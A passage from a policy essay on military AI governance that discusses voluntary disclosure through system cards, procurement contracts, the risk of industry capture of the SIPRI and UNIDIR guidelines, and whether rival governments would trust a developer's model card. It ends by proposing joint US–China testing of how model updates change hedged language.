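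The promises that firms dropped mostly restricted what they could sell and to whom. Keeping such a promise can be expensive, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed. Describing an update costs a developer much less, and firms have kept publishing system cards for years. Voluntary rules may therefore work better for disclosure than for restraint. The weakness is that a developer that writes its own card can leave out a test result that would embarrass it or delay a sale.

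Shoker and colleagues defended voluntary measures, arguing that they attract parties who would refuse a treaty and can grow into formal rules. Procurement is a quicker way to make these measures binding. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2026, SIPRI recommends that states publish clear expectations for suppliers of military AI. UNIDIR also intends its framework to show governments what responsible procurement looks like. A ministry could copy the finished guidelines into its contracts, and a supplier that hid a change would then breach its contract. These contracts would not bind a developer whose model weights a contractor had downloaded.

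### Firms that help to write the rules

In SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (26 November 2026), Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun accept that governments need industry's technical knowledge, but warn that its involvement can become undue influence over policies, norms and standards, which they treat as a form of regulatory capture. States have insisted that decisions about military AI remain theirs alone, but Blanchard and Bruun respond that formal control over a decision does not make it independent. A government also has to set the terms on which firms take part and know enough to judge what those firms tell it.

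The warning is clearly relevant to the UNIDIR framework. According to UNIDIR (2026), Microsoft contributes to the framework and supported the launch of RAISE, a series of expert meetings on which the framework builds. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026) discloses that Microsoft also helps fund UNIDIR's Security and Technology Programme. This does not show that Microsoft has shaped the guidelines improperly, and UNIDIR openly names it as a contributor. The unnamed contributors are more troubling, because outsiders cannot compare what those firms wanted with the final text.

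If the contributing firms captured the guidelines, the result would probably look unremarkable. The guidelines might recommend the tests those firms already run, make the army responsible for detecting changes after an update, or let the developer decide which changes are "significant" enough to announce. Each choice could be defended on technical grounds, and an official who had never trained a model would struggle to tell a real constraint from one that suits the firms.

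The 2023 workshop is open to the same suspicion, because OpenAI co-hosted it and the resulting list includes things OpenAI already did, such as publishing system cards. The list does not ask developers to let a customer's auditors inspect their main training data, which developers would have welcomed far less. However, most of the authors did not work for AI firms, and they were candid about the weaknesses of system cards. A list written without developers might have been more demanding, but it would also have been easier for developers to dismiss as unworkable.

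A further risk of leaving too much to industry concerns developers' expertise more than their motives. *Collaboration without over-reliance* (Bruun and Goussac, May 2026) reports hardly any mention of the law of armed conflict on the websites and recruitment pages of several suppliers, including Palantir, Lockheed Martin and Anthropic. A developer may report that its model hedges less without knowing that a missing "may" matters to an officer verifying a target. Bruun and Goussac want states to keep their own capacity to check suppliers' claims through independent testing, legal reviews and contracts that require disclosure.

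In September, SIPRI also held a closed dialogue between firms and officials, as part of a project that will recommend how states can turn legal commitments into standards and guidance for industry (SIPRI, 2026). Closed meetings help people admit problems, but they also make influence hard to trace. Publishing drafts along with the changes each firm requested would make it easier to trace, and governments could ask for this at the UN dialogues on military AI planned for Geneva in 2027 and 2028.

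### Why a rival might not believe a firm

Even an honest system card may not persuade a foreign government. An American developer is subject to American law and may want American military contracts, so Beijing could suspect that US officials had asked the developer to leave something out. Washington would have the same doubts about a card from DeepSeek or Alibaba. Either government might also read a candid list of faults as an attempt to make the model look weaker than it is.

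A developer has some reason to be truthful in its model card, because it gives the same card to banks, hospitals and its own country's army, and misleading a rival government would mean misleading them too. Foreign experts can also test many of the card's claims, either by buying access to the model or by downloading its weights. Officials in Beijing or Washington would trust those results more than the card. But both points apply only to the public model. The card for a government version has fewer readers, and foreign experts can't test that version, so the developer could describe it falsely at much less risk.

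*Trust by Design?* argues that a framework proposed for industry, which builds trustworthiness into AI from development to use, is also relevant to trust between states. It could be if it produced evidence that the other side could examine. Joint testing would provide such evidence better than a document would. Shoker and colleagues suggested that UNIDIR host a red-teaming exercise connected to the autonomous weapons talks. American and Chinese experts could, for example, give the same uncertain patrol reports to a public American model and a public Chinese one, before and after an update, and count how often each drops the word "may". Neither side would have to reveal what its army uses. The experts would learn how much an ordinary update can change a model's output, and what to ask the other side's army about its own models.
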